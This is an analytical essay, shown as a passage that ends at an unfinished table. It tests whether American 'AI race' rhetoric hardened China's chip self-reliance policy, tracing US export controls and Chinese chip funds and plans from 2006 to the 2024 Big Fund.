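# Has American talk of an AI race hardened Chinese policy? The evidence from China's drive for chip self-reliance

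## The warning about race talk and how to test it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since October 2022 the American government has limited sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run these systems, and of the machines that make the chips. Such rules, called export controls, ban the sale of listed goods or require a licence for it. Over the same years the Chinese government has put more money and pressure behind self-reliance, its aim of making key technologies at home so that foreigners cannot cut them off. Many American officials and executives describe the relationship between the two countries as a race that one side must win, often with lasting dominance as the prize. Critics call this race framing.

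Since 2018 some of those critics have warned that describing AI as a race could produce one, because Chinese leaders who keep hearing it from Americans may decide that they have to compete. The worry is reasonable, but the people who voice it have mostly offered it as a forecast and have done little to check it against Chinese behaviour. That behaviour now includes a national chip fund from 2024, official pressure on companies to avoid chips from the American firm Nvidia, programmes to make AI chips and chipmaking machines at home, and a series of state plans for AI. Evidence that Chinese policy has hardened would support the warning. Hardening here means a lasting shift towards more state money, more compulsion or less openness than earlier policy would have led one to expect. The comparison with earlier policy is the hardest part of the test, because China wanted its own chip industry long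 before anyone spoke of an AI race.

### What the critics claim

The worry about race talk predates the chip controls. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the harm done by talk of a race from the harm done by an actual race, which later writers often conflate. Either could raise the risk of conflict and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. The two Cambridge researchers wrote that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, and one of their examples was China's recent announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI. So even in this early version of the warning, China had some part in prompting the talk. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, took up the point and added that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

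Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, gave the fullest account of how talk in Washington could change policy in Beijing. She argued that AI companies talk about China to win over American officials, but that Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders come to believe the companies' claim that whoever falls behind in AI will live permanently under the other side's interests and values, it makes sense for them to try to catch up or, if they can't, to stop the other side, perhaps by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. Werner called the result a "feedback loop" in which Western talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's faster progress makes the talk look justified.

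Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She lists several Chinese steps, including limits on gallium and germanium exports, help for domestic makers of chipmaking tools, and the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024, the third phase of a state investment vehicle known as the Big Fund. But she presents these steps as retaliation for American trade restrictions, not for what Americans said. She also critiques a newspaper article by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as an example of race talk, but it came out in July 2024, two months after China announced the fund, so it can't have prompted the fund. Earlier talk might have, but she doesn't show that it did.

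Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at length. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found only one side telling the strong version of the race story. He saw mostly American companies competing with each other to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The "fiction" is the idea that China is in that contest for the sake of global dominance. He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI in more ordinary ways.

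Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks the prophecy is already coming true. He and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had argued in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, later that year, Triolo repeated their view that the contest already had many losers, and wrote that the arms race to AGI "now appears to be a self-fulfilling prophecy". He pointed to the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and to the efforts of Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, to rebuild China's chip supply chain. Yet in the same essay he says that officials in Beijing know the American story about AGI but have probably not thought through what it implies. If so, they are unlikely to be racing for AGI. Huawei also had a more direct reason to rebuild the supply chain, because American rules had cut it off from the old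 one.

As of October 2026, the critics still disagreed about whether the race had begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to get there first. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. They fear that American talk could goad Beijing into a race it has so far stayed out of. They cite only Werner's essay for this last claim, which is the most relevant one here.

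The weak version of the critics' warning is that race framing makes China compete harder and trust less. The strong version is that it makes China join a race to AGI or superintelligence that it was not running. Werner's loop requires only the weak version, though what she says about Taiwan goes well beyond it. Rendall and colleagues' argument requires the strong one. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also makes the general warning. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection's contributors think the arms-race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling by narrowing political choices.

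Evidence for the weak version is not enough to establish the strong one. A bigger chip fund, or an official hint to buy Huawei instead of Nvidia, would fit the weak version well. The strong version needs more specific evidence, such as the state gathering computing power into one place for a push to AGI. Yi-Ling Liu, a journalist who has written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, looked in 2026 and found no concerted move of that kind, as she reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's published plans also contain little about AGI.

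### Prophecy and security dilemma

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his best-known example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to take their money out, and the withdrawals ruin it. The belief was false when people first held it and became true because they acted on it. If China was already racing for AGI, the American belief was correct from the start and was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Any test therefore needs to establish, as a baseline, the course Chinese policy was already on. The AI case also differs from Merton's example because the depositors who held the belief made it come true themselves, whereas Americans hold this belief and Chinese leaders would have to make it come true. Something would have to convey the belief to them, which either American statements or export controls could do.

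The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in a 1978 article. One state arms to make itself safer, which makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defence, and when the two sides can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets both conditions. If the first country to reach AGI really could dominate the rest, coming second would be a defeat in itself, and the same chips can run hospital software or help to design weapons. The dilemma doesn't require either side to hold a false belief. American officials may be right that the Chinese army wants the chips, Chinese officials may be right that the controls hold back their economy, and each side can still push the other to escalate. A finding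 that China reacted to the controls would therefore fit a security dilemma whether or not the Americans were wrong about China to begin with.

### Controls and race talk, by date

American controls and American race talk developed over the same period, so it helps to compare them. The Cairo Review describes the main rules up to mid-2025, and Transformer collects many of the statements. The talk goes back at least to 2017, when Vladimir Putin made the remark that opens *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS.

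| Date | American controls | Race talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Putin says the leading nation in AI will "become the ruler of the world"; American defence circles take alarm at China's goal of leading by 2030 |
| April 2018 | | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook tells the Senate that limits on American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors |
| March 2021 | | A national commission under Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, warns that China's progress in AI should concern all Americans |
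| October 2022 | First broad rule on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first rule | |
| June to November 2024 | | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, writes that the survival of the free world is at stake; a congressional commission proposes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI |
| December 2024 | Many more Chinese firms go on the Entity List, whose members American companies may not supply without a licence; more tools come under control | |
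| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme (withdrawn in May) | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI takes a full-page advertisement: "America Must Win the AI War" |
| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet the earlier limits | |
| July 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume | The government's AI Action Plan declares a race for global dominance |
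| January 2026 | The H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, becomes eligible for case-by-case licences | |
| September 2026 | | President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |
| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | |

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the last of these rules in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (November 2026). That rule continues an expansion that American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces from chips to the machines that make them, and then to computing power that customers rent remotely.

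Much of the public talk about AGI as the finish line dates from 2024 or later, so China's reaction to the rules of 2022 and 2023 cannot have been a response to it. China could, however, have been responding to the vaguer talk of rivalry that began in 2017.

In most periods, American race talk and export controls got tougher together, so no one can say which Beijing was responding to. July 2025 was different. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI plan that month and also decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes the plan as treating AI like a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. If Chinese policy follows the controls, it should have relaxed somewhat in the months that followed, but if it follows the talk, it should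 not have relaxed at all. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs at the time, which makes the test messy, but it is about the best one available.

### Did race framing cause the controls?

Chinese leaders may turn out to respond to controls and ignore speeches. The critics could still be right if race framing is why Washington imposed the controls, but that claim needs its own evidence.

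Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim tried to supply it in an April 2026 paper, "When the Chips Are Down", and Liu's article in Transformer gives the main findings. In 2021 Schmidt's commission called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, in a report centred on the danger of losing to China. Several people who then worked on the October 2022 rule had been at the same few institutions, notably the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. One of them, Jason Matheny, had been a member of the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the ideas spread among officials that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reporters, summarizing their private conversations with President Biden's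 senior staff, wrote that every move had aimed to keep China from reaching AGI first.

Triolo gives much the same history in The Cairo Review. He traces the controls to the idea, popular among AI safety researchers, that governments could steer AI by restricting the hardware, and to a fashion in Washington for chokepoints, technologies that a rival needs and cannot make. On his account, a general worry about misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and former CSET staff in government turned that worry into policy.

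The obvious objection is that military reasons would have been enough to produce the October 2022 rule. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that American officials said the rule was meant to keep China from the chips behind its military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its broader economy. A government can want to keep supercomputers away from a rival's weapons laboratories without believing in any race to AGI. Triolo replies that the military case was mistaken, because the leading Chinese AI companies are civilian and build civilian products. He may be right, but the question here is whether officials believed the military case, since they could have acted on it even if it was mistaken.

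Liu's evidence has some gaps. Shared careers show who wrote the rule but not why. By her own account, senior officials became preoccupied with AGI mainly after ChatGPT, which appeared a month after the first rule, so that preoccupation explains the later rules better than the first. The Axios line summarizes private conversations at the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, the same framing led to the opposite policy. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, held that America wins the race when the world runs on American technology, and took this as a reason to keep selling chips to China. Race framing therefore can't by itself explain the ban, since it has also been used to justify sales.

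Still, the race framing probably had some effect. In a speech in September 2022, a few weeks before the first rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and called for as large a lead as possible. Keeping chips out of weapons programmes does not obviously require that. I would not put a number on this, but most likely military concerns would have led to some controls in 2022 anyway, and race framing helped make them as broad as they were and keep them growing. If so, a Chinese reaction to the controls would partly support the critics of race talk.

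### Rival explanations and what each predicts

We can ask four questions about each Chinese policy: when it began, what set it off, what reasons officials gave, and what happened when American policy changed. The answers are useful only if other explanations would predict different answers, and there are several serious alternatives.

The simplest alternative explanation is that China would have pursued chip self-reliance anyway. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and by 2019 Beijing had learned from American penalties on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei that depending on foreign chips was dangerous. On this view, race talk gave officials another argument for a plan they already had.

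A second possible explanation for China's drive for self-reliance is the loss of chip supply. A country that can no longer buy chips will try to make them, whatever anyone says about a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese responses feed each other, and Triolo reports that even Schmidt now more or less admits the controls sped China up. This explanation rules out a direct effect of race talk, but not the indirect effect critics describe, in which race talk led to the controls and China reacted to them.

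Ordinary demand could also make Chinese chipmakers grow fast, even with no change in policy. Chinese companies need chips to train and sell AI. David Feith, who defends the controls in an essay for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named scarce chips as the main limit on their ambitions.

Finally, officials may be bargaining, since a government that means to trade a restriction away has reason to make it look tougher than it is. When Beijing summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over an alleged security flaw in its chips, UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, interpreted the move as both pressure in the talks with Washington and a step towards domestic supply. Before a summit between the two presidents, Zhang (2026) expected chips and AI models to be among the most consequential issues under discussion.

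| Explanation | Timing | Reasons officials give | After American easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of words | Changes follow prominent American statements, even without a new control | American claims to dominance; the need to win or not to lose | No relaxation while the talk goes on |
| Lost supply | Changes follow new controls, in the goods those controls cover | Blocked supply and foreign chokepoints | Some relaxation, unless leaders expect the next ban |
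| Old aim | Changes keep to the schedule of earlier plans | The same language of self-reliance as before | No relaxation |
| Commercial demand | Growth follows spending on AI, and companies move before officials do | Shortage, price, business need | Companies go back to American chips if officials let them |
| Bargaining | Changes cluster around negotiations | Complaints tied to particular disputes | Pressure lifts once Washington concedes something |

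The outcomes in the last column are not decisive. If Washington eases its export controls and Beijing does not relax its policy, that could be because American rhetoric hardened the policy or because Beijing already wanted self-reliance. It also fits lost supply, if Chinese leaders no longer trust American promises. A relaxation by Beijing would be more informative, because it would count against the first two explanations. Commercial demand is easier to test. If companies want to buy American chips and officials stop them, demand is not the only cause.

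China's reasons for a policy are harder to use as evidence than the policy's dates. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messages and successive revisions of the rules. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he told it to master core technologies such as high-end chips. Every American chip rule from October 2022 to the stop on H20 sales came between the two speeches, yet the aim is recognisably the same. This favours the explanation that China is pursuing an old aim, although Xi could have repeated the aim while spending far more money on it.

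There is some direct evidence that people in China have heard American talk of a race, but not much. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This supports the weak version of the warning, but it is only one remark at one meeting. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, a 2025 article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains at length about American talk. But its complaint is largely that the West says China must not have certain technologies, which it compares to the Western embargoes of the Cold War.

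China's limits on exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths need separate treatment. Werner and Triolo both cite such measures as retaliation, and the timing supports this. In December 2024 Beijing banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States one day after Washington's new chip rule. The ban is evidence of retaliation but not of racing, because withholding metals from American factories does not increase China's own supply of AI chips. Beijing can also lift the ban as soon as it gets what it wants, while a chip factory remains after the state has paid for it.

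## Chinese chip self-reliance before the AI race, 2006 to 2019

The Chinese government was paying to reduce the country's dependence on foreign chips in the years after 2006, long before Washington's first broad rule on advanced chips in 2022. It raised the effort sharply in 2014 and again after 2018, and American talk about AI had little to do with either increase. This is fairly easy to show, but it is harder to say how seriously Beijing pursued self-reliance in those years, and the warning that race talk hardens Chinese policy depends a good deal on the answer.

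### The 2006 plan and its megaprojects

China's cabinet, the State Council, acknowledged in *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)* that imported technology had helped Chinese industry. But it warned that "core technologies cannot be purchased" in areas critical to the economy and to security, and it expected China to face "enormous pressures from developed nations" for a long time. It aimed to cut the country's dependence on imported technology to 30% or less by 2020.

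The plan also listed sixteen "megaprojects", large programmes that the state would pay for. Two of them concerned chips. Naughton (2021), in *The Turning Point*, puts the budget of the first, for electronic components, high-end chips and basic software, at an estimated 100 billion yuan. The second, for chip manufacturing, had 18 billion. Its managers were to bring 90-nanometre production into industrial use and acquire the key technologies for 45 nanometres. (The nanometre figure is the industry's label for a generation of chips, and smaller is more advanced.)

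Chip fabrication was also one of three areas in which Premier Zhu Rongji's earlier government had ended state programmes. The 2006 plan revived all three. The aim of making chips at home is therefore older than 2006, but Chinese leaders had been willing to drop it, so the baseline is not a continuous policy going back decades.

Naughton calls the early approach to the revival "cautious and incremental". In April 2008 the components programme became the first completely new megaproject to win approval. In practice it was a funding agency that gave research contracts to companies and institutes. Total spending on the megaprojects was only 6 billion yuan in 2008, but it jumped to 33 billion in 2009 and later settled at around 45 to 50 billion a year. The jump was part of the government's stimulus after the global financial crisis, not a response to a foreign threat to supply.

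The baseline period had no AI race talk, but American export controls were already in place. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, American policy by 2002 was already to let China buy older chipmaking equipment and to keep the most advanced for allies. Chinese planners therefore had some grounds for writing that money could not buy everything.

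### The 2014 outline and the first Big Fund

For several years after the plan, officials mostly described chips as an economic matter. *Chips for China I* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, finds that the main policy documents of 2011 and 2012 treated the industry as a foundation for growth and competitiveness and put little weight on national security. That changed in 2013. In September the vice premier Ma Kai tied chips to "national information security". Edward Snowden had begun disclosing American surveillance programmes three months earlier, which may well have contributed. Xi Jinping had also raised the subject that summer, calling for great efforts in "areas where our necks can be choked", according to Chinascope, which summarizes Chinese publications in English.

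The State Council's outline for the chip industry followed in June 2014. Its introduction described the industry as one that "supports economic and social development and safeguards national security". A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said China might be facing the industry's "last window of opportunity". As DigiChina explains, the Party had long regarded the first two decades of the century as an unusually favourable time for China to advance, and by 2014 it had begun to suggest that time was running out for chips. Officials were expressing this urgency four years before Washington cut off ZTE.

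Xinhua's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014) reported that the two main measures, a leading group of high officials and a national investment fund, were meant to help the industry catch up faster with international leaders. According to the translation that accompanies The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025), by 2015 the industry's sales were to pass 350 billion yuan and Chinese factories were to mass-produce 32- and 28-nanometre chips.

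The fund became the first phase of the Big Fund. Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, reported a planned size of 120 billion yuan and linked the policy to a shortage of funding among local manufacturers. The fund eventually raised 138.7 billion yuan. Its investors included the finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Provincial funds offered tens of billions of dollars more. In 2015, the Big Fund bought a stake in AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment.

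The fund's 138.7 billion yuan is more than seven times what the 2006 plan's chip manufacturing project had received, though a fund that buys shares is not directly comparable with a research budget. The state committed the money when there was no new American ban to react to. This is evidence against the view that China only became serious about chips when Americans started to treat it as a rival in AI.

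### Made in China 2025 and its targets

In May 2015 the State Council published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to upgrade manufacturing. The State Council (2015) opened the plan by saying that no nation had become strong without strong manufacturing, and that building an internationally competitive industry was the only way for China to raise its national strength, protect its security and become a world power. The following month, according to The Wire China, Premier Li Keqiang told a group of foreign chief executives that the core of Made in China should be "Chinese equipment". The US Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the plan as part of a continuum of Chinese industrial policies.

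The plan's best-known targets are 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70% by 2025. USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by an American technology trade group in Beijing, shows that these covered critical basic components in general, including parts for aircraft, railways and domestic appliances. The chip-specific targets are in a separate roadmap that an advisory committee under a vice premier issued in September 2015. In the English version, CSET's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), Chinese output was to meet 41% of domestic demand for chips in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030.

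It is hard to say how badly China missed these figures. The 41% starting point compares the Chinese industry's sales with the size of the Chinese market. The committee's definition of the industry seems to include design companies and packaging firms as well as factories, so one chip could be counted more than once, and exports count too. Counting only finished chips made and sold in China gives a lower share.

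Results for particular parts of the industry are clearer. A September 2024 review by Bernstein, an equity research firm, cited by CSIS, judged that China would probably beat the roadmap's goals for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The equipment goals were ambitious. Chinese companies were to supply half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre production by 2020, and CSIS also lists a goal of having a domestic machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits on silicon, by 2030. For 20- to 14-nanometre tools, the 2025 target was 30% according to CSIS, but 50% in CSET's translation of the roadmap's chart.

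CSIS found that Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while Bernstein estimated 15%. Both figures include advanced tools, which Chinese firms could hardly make at all, so the shortfall in older tools was smaller than these figures suggest, though probably still large.

In 2015, the roadmap committee advised the government to enlarge the national chip investment funds or to "establish phase II and phase III funds". Beijing set up a second fund in 2019 and a third in 2024. Since Chinese advisers had already proposed both, the existence of these funds is on its own weak evidence that American behaviour changed Chinese plans.

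### Xi on core technologies in 2016

Xi Jinping gave his fullest early statement on the subject in April 2016, in *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (Xi, 2016). He called foreign control of core technology "our greatest hidden danger". He said an internet company that depends on foreign components is like a house built on someone else's foundation, which might collapse at the first blow however large and beautiful it is. He repeated the 2006 planners' view that China could not buy core technology.

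Xi also admitted that the country had spent a fair amount on core technology and that the results were not yet very clear. He complained about research that produced only reports, which were then shelved. New Chinese products would naturally have faults, he said, but makers could improve them only if somebody used them. That was an obstacle for a chip industry, because a company that can buy a better foreign chip or tool has little reason to use a worse Chinese one.

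Xi rejected the view that China should shut itself off and start afresh, and he did not ask companies to stop buying abroad. He told officials to work out which technologies the country could import if they were secure, which it could develop with others, and which it had to master alone. This position is much more open than the line about hidden dangers suggests.

### The ban on ZTE, 2018

ZTE makes telecoms equipment and phones, and relied on American chips for both. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea, making false statements and obstructing justice, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The department suspended a further penalty, but activated it in April 2018 because it found that ZTE was still making false statements, particularly about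 whether it had disciplined the employees involved.

The order barred ZTE from American exports for seven years, until March 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, it also barred anyone from using an American item to install, maintain, repair or test equipment that ZTE already owned, even if that equipment was not subject to American export rules. Lawfare reported that within weeks the company was "fighting for its survival".

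Xi responded quickly. On 20 April he told a second cybersecurity conference, attended by the whole Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, that core technologies were "important instruments of the state". DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* reads the speech as putting more emphasis on homegrown technology, and places it in a wider dispute with Washington over trade, investment and industrial policy. Xi then visited technology companies in Wuhan, where, according to Caixin Global's *China Vows to Make Its Own Optoelectronic Microchips* (2018), he recalled that China had built atomic and hydrogen bombs and satellites despite a Western embargo. He added that in the next stage "we must cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves", in a translation quoted by Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance*.

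At the end of May, Xi addressed the country's leading scientists. The Hong Kong journalist Kinling Lo, in *Xi Jinping urges China to go all in on scientific self-reliance*, reported the speech at the time as a response to the gaps that the ZTE case had exposed. The Party published the full text only in March 2021. In *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi 2021), he tells the scientists that foreign control of key technologies "has not fundamentally changed", names high-end chips among the bottlenecks, and warns again that core technologies may not be for sale when China needs them. He mentions AI as one of several new technologies, alongside quantum information and blockchain. His ambition to make China the world's main centre of science is competitive, but the danger he describes is that China could lose its supply of key technologies.

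These speeches allow a rough comparison between American talk and American export controls. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in the same month that the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, but in Wuhan Xi talked about embargoes. Chinese business leaders reacted in much the same way. In May 2018 Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said the ZTE incident had shown that advanced mobile payments were not enough without phones, chips and operating systems.

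Washington soon relented, and by August the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) was appointing an official to monitor ZTE's compliance under a new settlement. But Washington could still take the same action against other companies, and Beijing did not relax. CSIS describes significant changes to chip policy in the following years, including an instruction to local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry.

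### The listing of Huawei, 2019

It did so a year later to a much larger company, Huawei. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 other companies, mostly Huawei's foreign affiliates, on the Entity List. As Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) explains, suppliers now needed a licence to send these companies any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules.

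At first the listing had large gaps. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts that Intel, Qualcomm and other American firms kept selling Huawei many advanced chips that they made outside the United States, where the rule did not apply. Huawei also designed replacements with American software and had factories abroad make them. Washington closed these gaps in May and August 2020 by extending its rules to chips that foreign companies made with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019.

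Xi responded publicly as he had over ZTE. Mai and Lee of the South China Morning Post reported that, on a trip to Jiangxi province days after the listing, he was preparing the country for long-term difficulties with the United States and urging businesses to own their core technologies.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading maker of memory chips, reacted less publicly. In 2019 it began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time at the company and its suppliers, according to CSIS, citing Nikkei Asia. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but its managers had seen what happened to other companies and feared they would be next.

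The second phase of the Big Fund followed in October 2019 with 204.1 billion yuan, almost 50% more than the first. Advisers had already proposed a second phase in 2015, and five years is a natural interval between phases because a fund needs time to invest its money. The American actions against ZTE and Huawei may have made the second phase larger or helped its managers raise the money, but the fact that it came five months after the Huawei listing isn't enough to show this.

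### Were these actions part of an AI race?

The reasons American officials gave for the two actions hardly involve AI. The case against ZTE was about sanctions and lying to investigators. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) listed Huawei on similar grounds, citing an indictment for alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran and obstruction of justice. According to the Federal Register (2019), the department also listed Huawei's affiliates because Huawei would otherwise probably use them to evade the restrictions. CSIS also notes a broader security motive, which at first concerned Huawei's role in building 5G networks and only later its chips.

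The official grounds may not have been the only motives. The Trump administration was also fighting Beijing over trade and objected to Made in China 2025, so Chinese leaders had reason to see both cases as part of an effort to hold back their industry. Some American officials probably saw them that way too. But a general wish to contain a commercial rival is not the same as framing AI as a race, and the critics' argument is distinctive because it concerns AI. The sanctions cases also had substance, and ZTE had admitted wrongdoing.

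American controls could therefore push China towards self-reliance without AI race talk. This makes the effect through controls look stronger and the effect of words look weaker, at least up to 2019. It also means that some of Beijing's distrust of the 2022 chip rules predated them.

### An old aim and an urgent one

A critic of race talk can accept this history and still object that governments announce many industrial goals and neglect most of them. If China was pursuing self-reliance half-heartedly until American hostility made it urgent, the hostility mattered a great deal, even though the goal stayed the same.

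The 2006 megaprojects started slowly, the equipment targets were far out of reach, and Xi himself was dissatisfied in 2016. In its paper on Huawei, CSIS argues that chip self-sufficiency was already a top industrial priority by 2014 and 2015 but became a top national security priority only after 2018. Axios made a similar judgement in 2018, writing that China had had such programmes for decades but that the focus was "rapidly intensifying" under American pressure. DigiChina found that officials connected chips with national security in 2013 and 2014, which complicates the CSIS dating but doesn't contradict it, since officials can put security in the preamble of a plan years before they treat it as an emergency.

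The reply also has a weakness, because urgency rose in 2014 too and the first Big Fund was hardly weak follow-through. The spending figures for equipment makers also show no obvious break after ZTE. CSIS found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese firms in the field grew very fast from 2015 onwards, both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. But Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, where a surge after 2019 would be most likely to show up, publish no such figures.

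The clearest change after 2018 was among customers. In 2016 Xi had complained that nobody used new Chinese technology. By 2019 YMTC was looking for Chinese suppliers on its own initiative, because its supply of American tools might be cut off. Fear of the next ban created a kind of demand that subsidies had not. CSIS, which generally defends the controls, accepts that they made both the government and companies keener on local equipment, but warns that this does not mean China can make it.

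The critics are right that how urgently China pursues a goal can matter more than how long it has had it, but before 2020 the urgency came from US actions against ZTE and Huawei. This history shows that race framing didn't create China's wish for its own chips, but it doesn't show whether the later framing, or the controls that came with it, made the effort larger, faster or more coercive.

Compulsion may be the easiest of these to detect. More money was likely anyway, since the funds were growing and advisers had recommended a third one in 2015. But in 2016 Xi held that China should keep importing whatever was safe to import, so official pressure on companies to refuse American chips that Washington was willing to sell them would be a real change.

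## The third national chip fund, 2024

China registered the third phase of the Big Fund on 24 May 2024, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) of capital, slightly more than the first two phases combined. It is the only phase that began after the American chip rules of October 2022, and Werner lists it among the Chinese steps that followed American restrictions. But the state's chip funds were already growing, so a larger third one does not by itself show that policy hardened. Better evidence is how much the fund differs from the first two phases, when officials planned it, and what it has bought.

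### Owners and capital

All 19 of the fund's shareholders belong to the state, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The finance ministry is the largest, with 17.44%, or 60 billion yuan. TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, lists China Development Bank Capital, part of a state policy bank, with 10.47%, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, an investment company of the Shanghai government, with 8.72%. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the six largest state banks had all disclosed contributions. Together they hold 33.14%, or 114 billion yuan, nearly twice the ministry's contribution.

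The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, which the shareholders have committed to pay into the company but do not have to pay at the start. China Construction Bank has ten years from registration to pay the 21.5 billion yuan it promised, Caixin reports. The fund puts money into smaller funds, each with its own field, which buy shares in chip companies. If a company does well, the fund can later sell the shares and get its money back.

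The headline sum is the most that shareholders have promised to pay in, not money that chipmakers have received. If every shareholder paid in equal instalments over ten years, the fund would take in about 34 billion yuan a year, or less than $5 billion. By June 2025 it had collected only part of the total, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China to pivot $50 billion chip fund to fighting U.S. squeeze*. Officials had become choosier after earlier spending produced few breakthroughs, but people familiar with the matter expected the shortfall to be temporary.

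Buying shares is still a large form of state support. *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports an analysis of the accounts of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore. SMIC booked $2.72 billion in government grants between 2018 and 2025, equal to 49% of its operating profit. In 2025 alone, minority investors put another $1.92 billion into its subsidiaries, where the national and local chip funds usually invest. Tung argues that these share purchases shouldn't be added to the grants as if they were profit, but that counting only the grants underestimates state support.

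### Comparison with the first two funds

*China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) gives the capital of all three funds. The table compares these sums with Chinese GDP, which the National Bureau of Statistics puts at about 64 trillion yuan in 2014, 99 trillion in 2019 and 135 trillion in 2024.

| Fund | Registered | Capital, billion yuan | Increase on previous fund | Share of that year's GDP |
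|---|---|---|---|---|
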